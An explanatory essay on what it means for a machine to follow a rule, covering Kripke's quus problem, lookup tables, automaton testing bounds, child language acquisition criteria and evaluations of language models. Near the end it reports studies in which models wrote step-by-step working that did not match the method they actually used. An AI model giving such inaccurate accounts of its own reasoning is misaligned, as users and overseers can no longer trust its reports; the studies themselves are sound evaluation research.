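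Some philosophers conclude that a machine cannot follow rules unless it belongs to a social practice. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a machine can produce every regularity of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. To follow the rule, Fenoglio argues, the machine must have a position in a practice in which others can challenge its performance, impose sanctions and demand reasons. No behavioural evidence could show that a system meets this condition, according to Fenoglio, because the condition concerns the system's standing among others and not its capabilities. On this view, even a language model that never made a mistake in a sum would not be following the rule, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the necessary standing.

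One answer is that training supplies a practice of correction. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that developed their own signals while learning to coordinate on a task. It argues that the reward for success provided a public standard by which a signal could be right or wrong. Whether the agents follow a rule or only behave in accordance with one then depends on a reader's philosophical commitments, but the structural facts are the same either way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this kind of argument when it is applied to language models. It holds that training on human feedback only superficially resembles the exchange of reasons, because a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has not made a commitment it is prepared to defend.

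Kripke was less restrictive than Fenoglio and allowed that we can describe Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, because we are applying our own community's criteria to him. It is not obvious why we couldn't apply the same criteria to a machine.

Whether a system can be answerable for its sums matters for some decisions. A professional body, for instance, can discipline an accountant but not a program. An employer cannot tell from this, however, whether the next sum will be right. Barman and colleagues observe that a shared practice determines which answer counts as correct but does not show what capacity produces the answer. An employer can therefore leave open whether the system is answerable, and ask what procedure it uses and how far that procedure will keep giving the right results.

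### Tables of stored answers

The simplest alternative to a rule is a list of answers. Ned Block's Blockhead, which takes its replies from a database of conversations, is an extreme case. If the database held every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, Blockhead would pass any conversation test of an hour or less, but Block argued that it would show only its programmers' intelligence. A similar table exists for every finite test of addition, so passing such a test does not logically guarantee that a system uses a general method.

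However, a table that is logically possible may be too big to exist. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 needs only 10,000 entries, which would fit easily on a memory card. A table for numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries. At five bytes per entry, it would take up 5 × 10²⁰ bytes, which is 250 million times the size of a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each (2 × 10¹² bytes).

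Even if the model had stored a trillion ten-digit sums, a pair chosen at random would be among them only once in 100 million tries. So if the model correctly answers just a few random sums of this size, it is not reading whole answers from a stored table.

This reply rules out a program that has stored the sums, but not one that uses a shortcut. Suppose a program adds column by column but works out the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right. If the digits in each of those three columns add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, which the program ignores, and it carries nothing. Three such columns in a row are rare, so the program gets about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right. It would make no mistakes in about three out of four tests of 100 random sums. But for 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,446 it gives 9,999,990,001, when the answer is 10,000,000,001.

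A tester who suspects this shortcut can expose it with one well-chosen sum. A shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder to expose. Language models need not add the way people do, since researchers have found quite different mechanisms for arithmetic inside them.

### Testing against every rival up to a given size

For some very simple machines, a finite test can exclude all rivals below a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. A parity checker, for example, accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the string contains an even number of 1s. It needs only two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

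If two automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on some string of length at most m + n − 2. This result goes back to Edward Moore's work in the 1950s.

To see why, we can sort all m + n states into groups, with two states in the same group if no string tried so far distinguishes them. The empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones, which makes two groups. We then try strings of one symbol, then two, and so on. If one increase in length splits no group, no later increase will either, so each increase must split at least one group until the splitting stops. There can be at most m + n groups, so starting from two groups, at most m + n − 2 splits are possible.

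A parity checker has two states. If an automaton with at most ten states differs from it at all, the two differ on some binary string of length ten or less. There are 2,047 such strings, counting the empty one, so a machine with at most ten states that classifies all of them correctly will classify every string correctly, however long. This is a strong conclusion from a short test, since there are roughly 10²³ ways to build a ten-state automaton with a given starting state.

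The number of strings needed grows quickly as the limit on the rival's size rises. Excluding every rival of up to 20 states in this way takes about two million strings, and excluding those of up to 100 states takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Choosing the strings more cleverly can reduce the number only to a limited extent. For example, a machine with only 32 states can check parity correctly except when a string begins with one secret sequence of 30 digits, after which it always gives the wrong answer. A tester who doesn't know the sequence would have to try all of the roughly 1.07 billion possible openings to be certain of finding it.

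No finite test is enough if the rival machine can be any size. For any test, there is a larger machine that counts the symbols in each string and starts giving wrong answers just beyond the longest length tested. This is the quus problem again, and here it arises because the tester has not limited what the rival can be.

### Learners that do not read size

Finite automata cannot add numbers of unlimited length if they must read all of one number before the other, because they would need to remember the first. Rule-learners with a growing memory therefore need a different argument. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) provides one, based on what information a learner uses to decide what to do next.

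The learner's "situation" is everything that its next action depends on. A "coordinate" is a quantity in the situation that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, a count or the time. A "coincidence" is whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers however long the input is.

Reversing a string shows the difference. One learner stores each symbol under its position and looks up the positions in reverse order. If it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, position 41 is new to it, and its training doesn't determine what it will do there. A second learner raises a counter by one for each symbol it receives. To answer, it retrieves the symbol it received when the counter last had its current value, then lowers the counter by one, and repeats. It uses only whether the current value matches an earlier one, not the value itself. This learner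 can encounter only eight situations, all of which occur with strings of one or two symbols.

The first part of He and Wu's theorem concerns learners that read a coordinate while they answer. For any length of training input, such a learner has a counterpart that behaves identically in every situation training produces but answers some longer input differently. The proof constructs this counterpart by changing the learner's answers only where the coordinate takes a value that never occurred in training. Most language models receive information about each token's position, so this part of the theorem applies to them wherever their answers depend on that information.

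The second part concerns learners whose situations contain only coincidences, the present symbol, and states and records from finite sets. For every task there is a size, which He and Wu call N_teach, such that any learner in the class that is correct on all inputs up to that size is correct on every input its memory can hold. If there are finitely many situations and possible actions, there are finitely many rules a learner could have. Each wrong rule first fails at some input size, and N_teach is the largest of these sizes. A learner that makes no errors on inputs up to N_teach therefore has a correct rule.

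He and Wu take this as an answer to Kripke's sceptic, and it does settle how a learner known to belong to the class will continue. But right answers alone cannot show that a learner belongs to the class. Someone has to know how it is built or find out by experiment what it reads. A sceptic about meaning could also ask what makes one description of the learner's internal states the correct one, which the theorem does not address.

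At a smaller size, a correct procedure has already met every situation it will ever meet. This size is 2 symbols for reversal and 9 for binary addition. He and Wu found these figures by running procedures they had written by hand on random inputs and noting when new situations stopped appearing. The addition procedure met 67 situations in all.

Training up to this smaller size is enough to teach the rule only if the learner also matches the procedure in how it moves its counters and what it records. A learner that gives the same answers by another method may go wrong on longer inputs, and spare internal states make this easier. If a procedure needs k states and a learner has K, the learner can use the extra states to count symbols and change its behaviour after a certain number. He and Wu prove that N_teach is then at least K/k − 1, with K/k rounded down. For a ten-state procedure and a learner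 with 1,000 states, a test on inputs of up to 98 symbols could not exclude every wrong rule.

### A quus that training produced

He and Wu then trained machines to see which rules the machines would learn. He and Wu built the memory from sets of cyclic counters and trained only the controller, a small neural network that moves the counters without seeing their values. The counters could distinguish 2,310 moments during training, and the researchers could replace them with larger ones afterwards.

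Three machines were trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols. With larger counters, each reversed a random string of a million symbols without error. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and was no better than chance by length 50. This shows that a learner's design can greatly affect what it learns from the same kind of evidence, though a five-layer transformer is a poor guide to what large language models can do.

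Three other reversal machines were trained on strings of up to three symbols. This was enough to learn the rule, because strings of up to two symbols already cover every situation the correct procedure has to handle. But the machines learned something else, and on strings of 41 to 500 symbols they got between 51% and 98% of the symbols right.

Binary addition gave a clearer example. Machines trained on sums of up to ten symbols gave the right answers at those lengths. He and Wu then gave each machine 256 sums of two 100-digit binary numbers, and none of the answers were right. The machines got 4% to 11% of the four lowest digits wrong, but 37% to 49% of the digits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would get about 50% wrong. He and Wu call this a quus found by training. It departs from addition gradually, unlike Kripke's function, but a tester who used only short sums would have seen no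 sign of it.

After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, the machines got 99.2% to 100% of the same long sums exactly right. More experience had almost removed the false rule. But one of the machines trained on sums of up to forty symbols got only 70.7% of the long sums exactly right. The trained controllers also fall slightly outside the theorem, which assumes a finite number of states. Their states varied continuously, although noise during training pushed them towards a few distinct values.

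These results weaken the argument from simplicity. Addition is simpler to state than whatever the ten-symbol machines were doing, and their training examples covered every situation that the procedure for addition involves. Training still produced a different rule that fitted the same examples.

He and Wu also describe a way to look for a coordinate without using long inputs. They gave some controllers the number of the current step, then increased that number by up to 460 while keeping the strings at 31 to 40 symbols. Machines that reversed strings changed no answers, and they were perfect at length 500. Machines that did modular arithmetic changed 33% to 55% of their answers, and they got only 29% to 67% right at length 500. This test needs more access than an ordinary list of questions, because the tester must be able to change the position information the system receives.

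### Which rivals a threshold excludes

The same score can be weak or conclusive evidence, depending on what else could have produced it. Suppose a system gets all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 right. If it might be using a stored table, the score gives no reason to expect it to add three-digit numbers correctly. But suppose the tester knows that the system works from right to left, treats every column alike, reads blanks as zeros, and passes one of only two possible marks from each column to the next. Then the same score shows that it will add numbers of any length correctly, because two-digit sums already contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and the hundreds column of each answer shows whether the tens column passed on the right mark.

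A minimum competence threshold for following a rule needs to state which rival explanations it should rule out, as well as a range and a pass mark. For addition, it might require a system to get at least 99% of 1,000 random ten-digit sums right, and also all of a separate set with carries that run through every column. Passing would rule out a lookup table of complete sums and a shortcut that handles carries across only three columns, but not a system that changes its method at eleven digits. If the claim extends to longer numbers, the tester has to include some or have another reason to rule out such a change, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

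Nobody can list every rival explanation of a large language model's behaviour, and the model has too many internal states for an exhaustive test like the one for parity. A claim that it follows a rule therefore remains open to correction by a rival nobody has considered. If someone later suspects that the model goes wrong whenever both numbers end in 7, the tester can add such sums, and the earlier tests still count against the rivals they were chosen to exclude.

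## How researchers decide that a language learner has acquired a rule

Long before language models existed, researchers who study how children learn to talk had to distinguish learned rules from memorized examples. A child who says "dogs" may know how to form English plurals, or may have heard the word and remembered it. The researchers developed tests that a child cannot pass from memory, and explicit standards for deciding when a learner has acquired a rule. Some of their methods are now used to test neural networks.

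### Invented words

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko asked children to add endings to words she had made up. In the best-known item, she showed a child a picture of a bird-like animal and said, "This is a wug." She then showed two of them and asked the child to complete the sentence "There are two ___." A child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have memorised it. But nobody had told these children the plural of "wug", so a child who said "wugs" could not be recalling the answer.

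Berko tested preschoolers aged four and five and first-graders aged five and a half to seven. She also tested twelve adults, and counted a child's answer as correct if it matched theirs. The English plural has three spoken forms: an "s" sound ("cups"), a "z" sound ("dogs"), and an extra syllable ("glasses"). The regular past tense has a similar set, with an extra syllable in words like "melted". Berko included a few real words to check whether the children already knew examples of each form.

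| Word | Real or invented | Preschoolers correct | First-graders correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| wugs | invented | 76% | 97% |
| zibbing | invented | 72% | 97% |
| glasses | real | 75% | 99% |
| tasses | invented | 28% | 39% |
| nizzes | invented | 14% | 33% |
| melted | real | 72% | 74% |
| motted | invented | 32% | 33% |

Almost all the first-graders could say "glasses", but most could not extend the pattern to "tass". A researcher who tested only real words would have wrongly concluded that they knew the rule. Their errors were systematic, though, and most left the word unchanged, saying "two tass". Berko concluded that the children were following a simpler rule than adults do, adding an "s" or "z" sound unless the word already ended in a similar sound.

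Whether a child passes also depends on how finely the tester divides the skill. Of all the children, 28% said "two nizzes", but 49% produced the same sounds in "the niz's hat". Testing plurals and testing possessives could therefore lead to different verdicts on whether a child can add the extra syllable.

Berko's percentages are the shares of children who gave a particular answer. Although 76% of preschoolers said "wugs", it does not follow that any of them would have got three quarters of new plurals right. Berko set no pass mark for an individual child.

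A child can't have memorized the plural of an invented word, but might still form it without a general rule, by copying the ending of a similar word. "Wug", for example, sounds like "bug" and "mug". A language model may well have read "wugs" itself, because Berko's test words have appeared in textbooks for decades. Testing a model therefore requires newly invented words, just as testing addition requires long random numbers that the model is unlikely to have seen.

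### First use and reliable use

In 1973 the psychologist Roger Brown, who had studied recordings of three children's everyday speech, set a standard for deciding when an individual child has acquired a grammatical form. He counted only contexts that require the form. English requires a plural after "two", for example, so "two dog" counts as an omission. By Brown's criterion, a child has acquired a form after supplying it in at least 90% of the contexts that require it, in each of three successive two-hour samples of speech. Brown applied this to 14 small words and endings and found that the three children acquired them in roughly the same order.

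A long time can pass between a child's first use of a form and the child using it nearly every time it is needed. Manfred Pienemann, who studies second-language learning, sets the threshold near the start of that period. His "emergence criterion" is met when a learner first uses a form productively, even if the learner still makes many mistakes. One instance is not enough, because beginners memorise whole phrases such as "What's your name?" For a verb ending, the learner must use the same ending on different verbs ("eats", "sleeps") and the same verb with different endings ("walk", "walks", "walked"). For a sentence pattern, the usual minimum is three instances with different words.

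Suppose Mira is learning English, and a sample of her speech contains 40 places where a verb needs the ending "-s", as in "she plays". She supplies it 14 times, on eight different verbs, and elsewhere she says "play" and "played". She passes the emergence criterion because she varies both the verbs and the endings, but she fails Brown's because 14 out of 40 is only 35%. Another learner might supply the ending in 19 places out of 20, but always in the word "likes". If he did the same in the next two samples, he would pass Brown's criterion, though he may have memorised a single word.

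The emergence criterion tests whether a learner has begun to build the form instead of repeating it, while Brown's tests whether the learner uses it reliably. A model that carried correctly in 35% of the columns that required carrying, across many pairs of digits, would be in Mira's position. It would be useless for adding up bills, but a researcher studying when models begin to learn addition would not want to record that it had learned nothing.

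Variation across words is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some German schoolchildren in their first years of English asked questions such as "What do you elephant?", meaning "Do you have an elephant in your picture?" They had stored "What do you" as a single piece and could put almost any word after it. The problem is bigger with a language model, because it has probably read every common verb with every ending. Three different verbs ending in "-s" may be good evidence that a beginner who has heard little English has acquired the rule, but they are almost no evidence that a model trained on trillions of tokens has.

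### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Brown and Pienemann judge what learners produce. The linguist Charles Yang instead tries to predict, from the words a learner knows, whether the learner will form a rule at all. Most rules of grammar have exceptions, such as "went" and "sang", and at some point there are too many for a rule to be worth having. As Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it, a rule that could apply to N words is productive, meaning that learners extend it to new words, if and only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

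e ≤ N / ln N

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 words, 21 for 100 and 144 for 1,000, so the proportion of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls from 40% to about 14%.

The formula comes from comparing search times. Yang assumes that a speaker either stores every word's form in a list, with the most common words first, or stores only the exceptions and checks them before applying the rule. Checking each entry takes one step. He also assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the third occurs a third as often. The learner adopts whichever method is faster on average.

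With nine words, searching the full list takes an average of 9 / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/9), or about 3.18 steps. If there is a rule with four exceptions, a speaker finds an exception in an average of 4 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 1.92 steps, and takes 4 steps to reach the rule for any of the other five words. Weighting these by 4/9 and 5/9 gives about 3.08 steps, so using the rule is slightly faster than searching the full list. With five exceptions, the average rises to about 3.44 steps, so searching the full list is faster. The formula gives the same result: 9 / ln 9 is about 4.1, which allows four exceptions but not five.

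Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016), in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, tried this prediction on 15 children whose average age was seven and a half. The children learned nine nouns in an invented language. For one group, five nouns formed their plural with "ka" and the other four each had their own marker. For the other group, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The researchers then showed the children new nouns and asked for the plurals, as Berko had done.

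When the rule had four exceptions, the children used "ka" on 91.7% of the new plurals, and six of the seven children used it every time. When it had six, they used "ka" on 16.9%, and only one of the eight used it every time. Twenty adults instead used "ka" nearly as often as they had heard it, 65% of the time with four exceptions (they had heard it 75% of the time) and 52% with six (they had heard it 58%). The principle may therefore describe only children, though Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults might also follow it if they had many more nouns to keep track of.

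The experiment shows a sharp change between four and six exceptions, but the researchers did not test five. A test with five would still not have distinguished Yang's formula from the simpler idea that children adopt a rule when most of the nouns follow it, because both allow at most four exceptions among nine nouns. The limits differ for larger vocabularies. With 100 nouns, for example, a simple majority would allow 49 exceptions, while Yang's formula allows only 21.

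Yang's study of verbs that can take two objects, as in "give her a book", is a better test of the difference. Of the 40 most common verbs in the study, 10 do not allow the pattern, which is just within the limit of 10.8. This would explain why young children overextend it and say things like "I said them no". Of the 50 most common, 16 do not allow it. Most still do, but the exceptions exceed the limit of 12.8, so Yang predicts that children will give up the general rule as they learn more verbs, and will instead memorise which verbs permit the pattern.

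Yang acknowledges that the formula relies on an approximation that holds only when N is fairly large, that nobody understands why it works as well as it does for small vocabularies, and that it is hard to find out how many words and exceptions a particular child knows. More seriously, the calculation weights exceptions by their share of the vocabulary instead of by how often people use them. In English, many of the most common verbs are irregular. If the exceptions were always the most common words, a speaker using a rule would find each exception as quickly as before and reach every other word sooner. The rule would then be faster no matter how many exceptions there were, so search time could not be used to set a limit on their number.

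The principle has nevertheless been useful in computer models of learning, because it specifies exactly when to generalise. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) describes a program that uses it as a threshold. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to count as a general rule, so the program divides the nouns by gender and sound and searches for a rule within each group. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), which applies the principle to a language model, highlights its prediction that repetition should not matter once a learner has met enough different words. Reading "walked" a million times would then make a model no more likely to add "-ed" to a new verb than reading it ten times. A model whose answers depended on the number of repetitions would resemble the adults in the experiment more than the children.

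### The past-tense dispute

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. They gave it no rule, and it learned only the strengths of connections between sound features of the two forms. They started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children go from "went" to "goed". It later recovered, and it also gave correct past tenses for many verbs it had never met. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one.

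In a long 1988 reply, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the childlike errors came from the sudden change in the training verbs, and they found no similar change in what children hear. They also examined the network's mistakes on new verbs, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". A child who has learned to add "-ed" may say "goed", but does not say "membled". Kripke's community would recognise "goed" as a slip in a familiar procedure and find "membled" bizarre. Pinker and Prince also objected that a network which receives only sounds cannot give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

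According to Yang, the two sides of the later debate agreed that people produce irregular forms from associative memory, but disagreed about whether speakers add "-ed" by a rule or produce regular forms from associations too. Correct answers on invented verbs could not settle this, because a network that has learned which sounds go together can also extend the pattern to new verbs. People also sometimes extend irregular patterns by analogy. When Berko asked for the past tense of "gling", 75% of the adults said "glang" or "glung", while nearly all the children who answered added "-ed".

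A learner that relies on similarity should become less accurate as new verbs become less like the ones it knows, whereas a learner with a rule that applies to any verb should be equally accurate on all of them. A test of whether a network has the rule should therefore include verbs unlike any in its training data.

### A language model tracked through training

Developmental psychologists have also studied when children learn that people can hold false beliefs. In a typical story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study while he is away. To say correctly where Ed will look, a child has to distinguish what Ed believes from what is true. In a well-known 1983 study, none of the three-year-olds answered this kind of question correctly, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

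Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of these stories to 17 language models. They also tested copies of one model family, OLMo 2, saved at different points during training. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could check that their stories were not in it, though it may well contain other stories with the same plot.

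They compared this skill with grammar, which they measured with a test covering 67 grammatical phenomena. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above 80% on the grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens of training. It needed at least 300 billion tokens before its scores on the false-belief stories stayed above chance, which was 50% because the model chose between two locations. Its grammar scores then remained stable, but its scores on the stories continued to fluctuate.

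The model had to score 80% to pass on grammar, but only reliably above 50% to pass on false beliefs. This makes it hard to interpret the twelvefold gap as a measure of how much harder one skill is. But it does not undermine the finding that the model learned grammar first, because grammar had the higher pass mark. If the researchers had required 80% on the false-belief stories as well, the model would have taken longer to pass, if it passed at all.

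The choice of questions affected the verdict even more. In half of the stories, the character watches the object being moved and so has a true belief about where it is. The questions also came in two wordings, such as "Ed goes to get the keys from the..." and "Ed thinks the keys are in the...". The scores below are from the end of the main phase of training.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
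|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

A tester who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" and a pass mark of 80% would pass the two largest models, which both beat the 83% that people scored on false-belief questions. But a program that always named the object's original location would get 100% on those stories and 0% on the true-belief ones. The 13-billion model's scores with "thinks", 94% and 19%, are close to that. With "goes", the 7-billion model comes close to always naming the new location. All four models would fail if the pass mark were 80%, or even 50%, in every column.

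Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" misleads the models. People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it or know that it is shut, so a model may learn to treat the word as a sign that the belief is false. To test this, the researchers measured how "thinks" changed the internal activity of one 7-billion-parameter model, then added that change while the model answered questions worded with "goes". As they had expected, its answers improved on false-belief stories and got worse on true-belief ones.

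They argue that it is fair to credit a model with understanding other people's beliefs only if it does equally well whether the belief is true or false. They do not conclude that the models lack the skill altogether, since the association with "thinks" may be interfering with real reasoning about beliefs. Mira's case is similar. A tester looking for the first signs of a skill could reasonably credit the 32-billion-parameter model with something, while one who needed dependable answers could not.

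## Tests that change the task to expose copying and shortcuts

True-belief stories are useful in a false-belief test because a program that always names an object's original location gets them wrong. The same reasoning works for any skill. A tester thinks of another procedure that could have produced the system's correct answers so far, then asks the system questions on which that procedure and the intended rule give different answers.

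*Learning to Execute* (2014), a paper on an early experiment in which a neural network learned to predict the output of short computer programs, describes two alternatives to ordinary addition. One adds each column without carrying. The other stores the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers and uses them to add longer numbers two digits at a time, without carrying from one two-digit block to the next.

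| Procedure | 2,341 + 1,235 | 2,348 + 1,236 | 2,378 + 1,256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 3,576 | 3,584 | 3,634 |
| Ignoring carries | 3,576 | 3,574 | 3,524 |
| Stored two-digit sums | 3,576 | 3,584 | 3,534 |

All three procedures get the first sum right, so it does not distinguish them. The program that ignores carries gets the second wrong, but only the third makes both rivals fail. The rivals can still get many random sums right. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, 3,025 involve no carry, so a program that ignored carries would get about 30% of them right. The program with stored two-digit sums would get about half of all four-digit sums right. The network in *Learning to Execute* was tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on, so its score could not show how far it relied on methods like these.

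### Two early examples

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, when the second sentence reuses words from the first, it often follows from it, so a model can do well by answering "yes" whenever the words overlap. The researchers wrote pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The models did well on pairs where the shortcut worked and scored far below chance on most of the others. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, the models improved greatly. A published test of this kind may therefore become less informative as its examples are added to training data.

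In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. The better models still solved most of the problems with new numbers, whereas a model that only retrieved stored answers would fail almost all of them. The better models therefore had some method that worked on new numbers, though it was less reliable than their original scores suggested. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites this work as evidence that language models predict likely text instead of applying rules, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

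Newer models do much better when tasks are changed in these ways. GPT-5.4 did well on all but the longest of Jiang and Zhai's reworded ordering problems, and the leading models did well on the variants in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### What each kind of change rules out

The smallest change is to write new questions of the same kind. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) repeated a psychological study of when people judge that someone has broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. Some cases violate the rule's wording and others its purpose. The researchers wrote new cases that first appeared online after the models' training data ended. If a model responds to these as it does to the originals, memory of the originals cannot fully explain its responses. But a shortcut that works on the old questions will usually work on the new ones, so this change does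 little to rule out shortcuts.

Changing the numbers or names in a known problem rules out a stored answer to that problem. But the model may still have stored a recipe for that type of story, such as "subtract what they used, then multiply by the price", which it would apply even where it doesn't fit. Testers can check for this by changing the story while keeping the calculation, or by adding details that suggest the wrong recipe. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw et al. (2025) place addition problems in increasingly distracting contexts to test whether models can ignore irrelevant cues.

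Changing a convention tests whether a procedure depends on familiar notation. For example, a tester can ask for sums in base 8, where a column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10. The sums should have different answers in the two bases. The sum 23 + 34 is 57 in both, because no column reaches 8. But 25 + 34 is 61 in base 8 and 59 in base 10, so it exposes a model that has ignored the new convention.

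Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, and the models' accuracy fell to 7.5% or lower. When they swapped the two numbers in each sum, the models gave a different answer in up to 20% of cases. A tester can find this inconsistency without knowing the right answer, but a program that ignores carries would pass the check because it makes the same mistake in either order.

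High scores on addition problems longer than those in training show that a model isn't relying on a table of stored sums or a procedure that works only at familiar lengths. A model that has the right rule may still score low if it applies the rule unreliably.

The tester can also state the rule in the prompt, so that a failure can't be due to the model's not knowing which rule to use. A model that answers correctly may still have used its ordinary method instead of the stated rule. In Yan and colleagues' tests, stating the rule reduced performance by about 29%.

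### Writing a formula and then using it

Barman and colleagues, who applied Kripke's quus example to language models, combined several of these changes. They took 214 school maths problems and paired each with a new one that had a different story and numbers but needed the same calculation. In one original, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, reserves 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula for both is (a − b − c) × d.

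The models first solved the new problems directly. In a separate test, they wrote a formula for each original problem, using letters the researchers had assigned to the quantities. They then received their own formula with the values from the new problem and had to work out the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the new problems directly and 86.9% using its own formulas. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 90.2% and 72.0%.

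The direct scores already make it unlikely that the models were recalling whole answers, since the researchers wrote the new versions themselves. The second test adds a large difference between two models that had looked almost equal. But many people can solve a word problem without being able to write the algebra for it, so the smaller model's 72% is better evidence of a weakness in writing and using formulas than of an inability to solve the problems.

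A model that has written a formula may still reach the answer some other way. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and answered 181 of those correctly. Its overall score of 86.9% corresponds to 186 correct answers, so five were on problems where its formula was wrong.

Barman and colleagues then made the largest number in each new problem 13 digits long. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5% and Qwen3-8B's to 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. These drops could reflect harder arithmetic or an inability to extend a rule to unfamiliar values. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the same labelled values without a formula. It scored about the same, 45.3%, so most of its loss seems to have come from calculating with long numbers.

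### A rule supplied in the prompt

Barman and colleagues also gave models a complete rule for addition. The model adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer so far, removes the used digits, and repeats until none are left. No step requires more than adding two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. The model had to write out the numbers, carry and partial answer at every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%.

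The written steps cast doubt on the high scores as well. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct series of steps. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, for example, it removed the used digits properly but wrote 0 as the new digit every time. Its last step would have returned 100,000, yet the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. In tests of up to 50 digits, it wrote the correct new carry in 49.4% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own written steps.

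Qwen3-32B was evidently adding by some other method while writing out a faulty imitation of the rule. Having the rule still helped with long numbers. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked for the sum alone, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. A tester who saw only this improvement might have concluded that the model was following the rule.

The researchers found a similar gap in geometry. They gave each model a criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked 500 yes-or-no questions about particular points. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered 57.4% correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6%. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the answers alone gave little information about whether the model had applied the criterion.

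All ten models in these experiments are well behind the current frontier. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do, but testers can compare those systems' answers with their written steps in the same way.

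### Right answers on abstract puzzles

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 480 visual puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and compared the models' rules with those of people who had done the same puzzles.

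When the researchers presented the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1%, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. With access to Python, o3 scored about the same, 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct grids in that condition came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in a way the puzzle's designers had not intended. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify about 19% of the people's rules.

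In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead described finding the least common colours, sorting them by their digits and choosing the second smallest. Both rules give 4 for the row 1, 4, 7. The row 4, 7, 1 would distinguish them, because the intended rule gives 7 and the other still gives 4.

A model's stated rule may differ from the procedure it used, just as Qwen3-32B's written steps differed from its actual procedure. Beger and colleagues checked and found that the finished grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The stated rules are therefore fairly good evidence of the procedure used, though human judges had to classify them. When four judges classified the same rules independently, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time.

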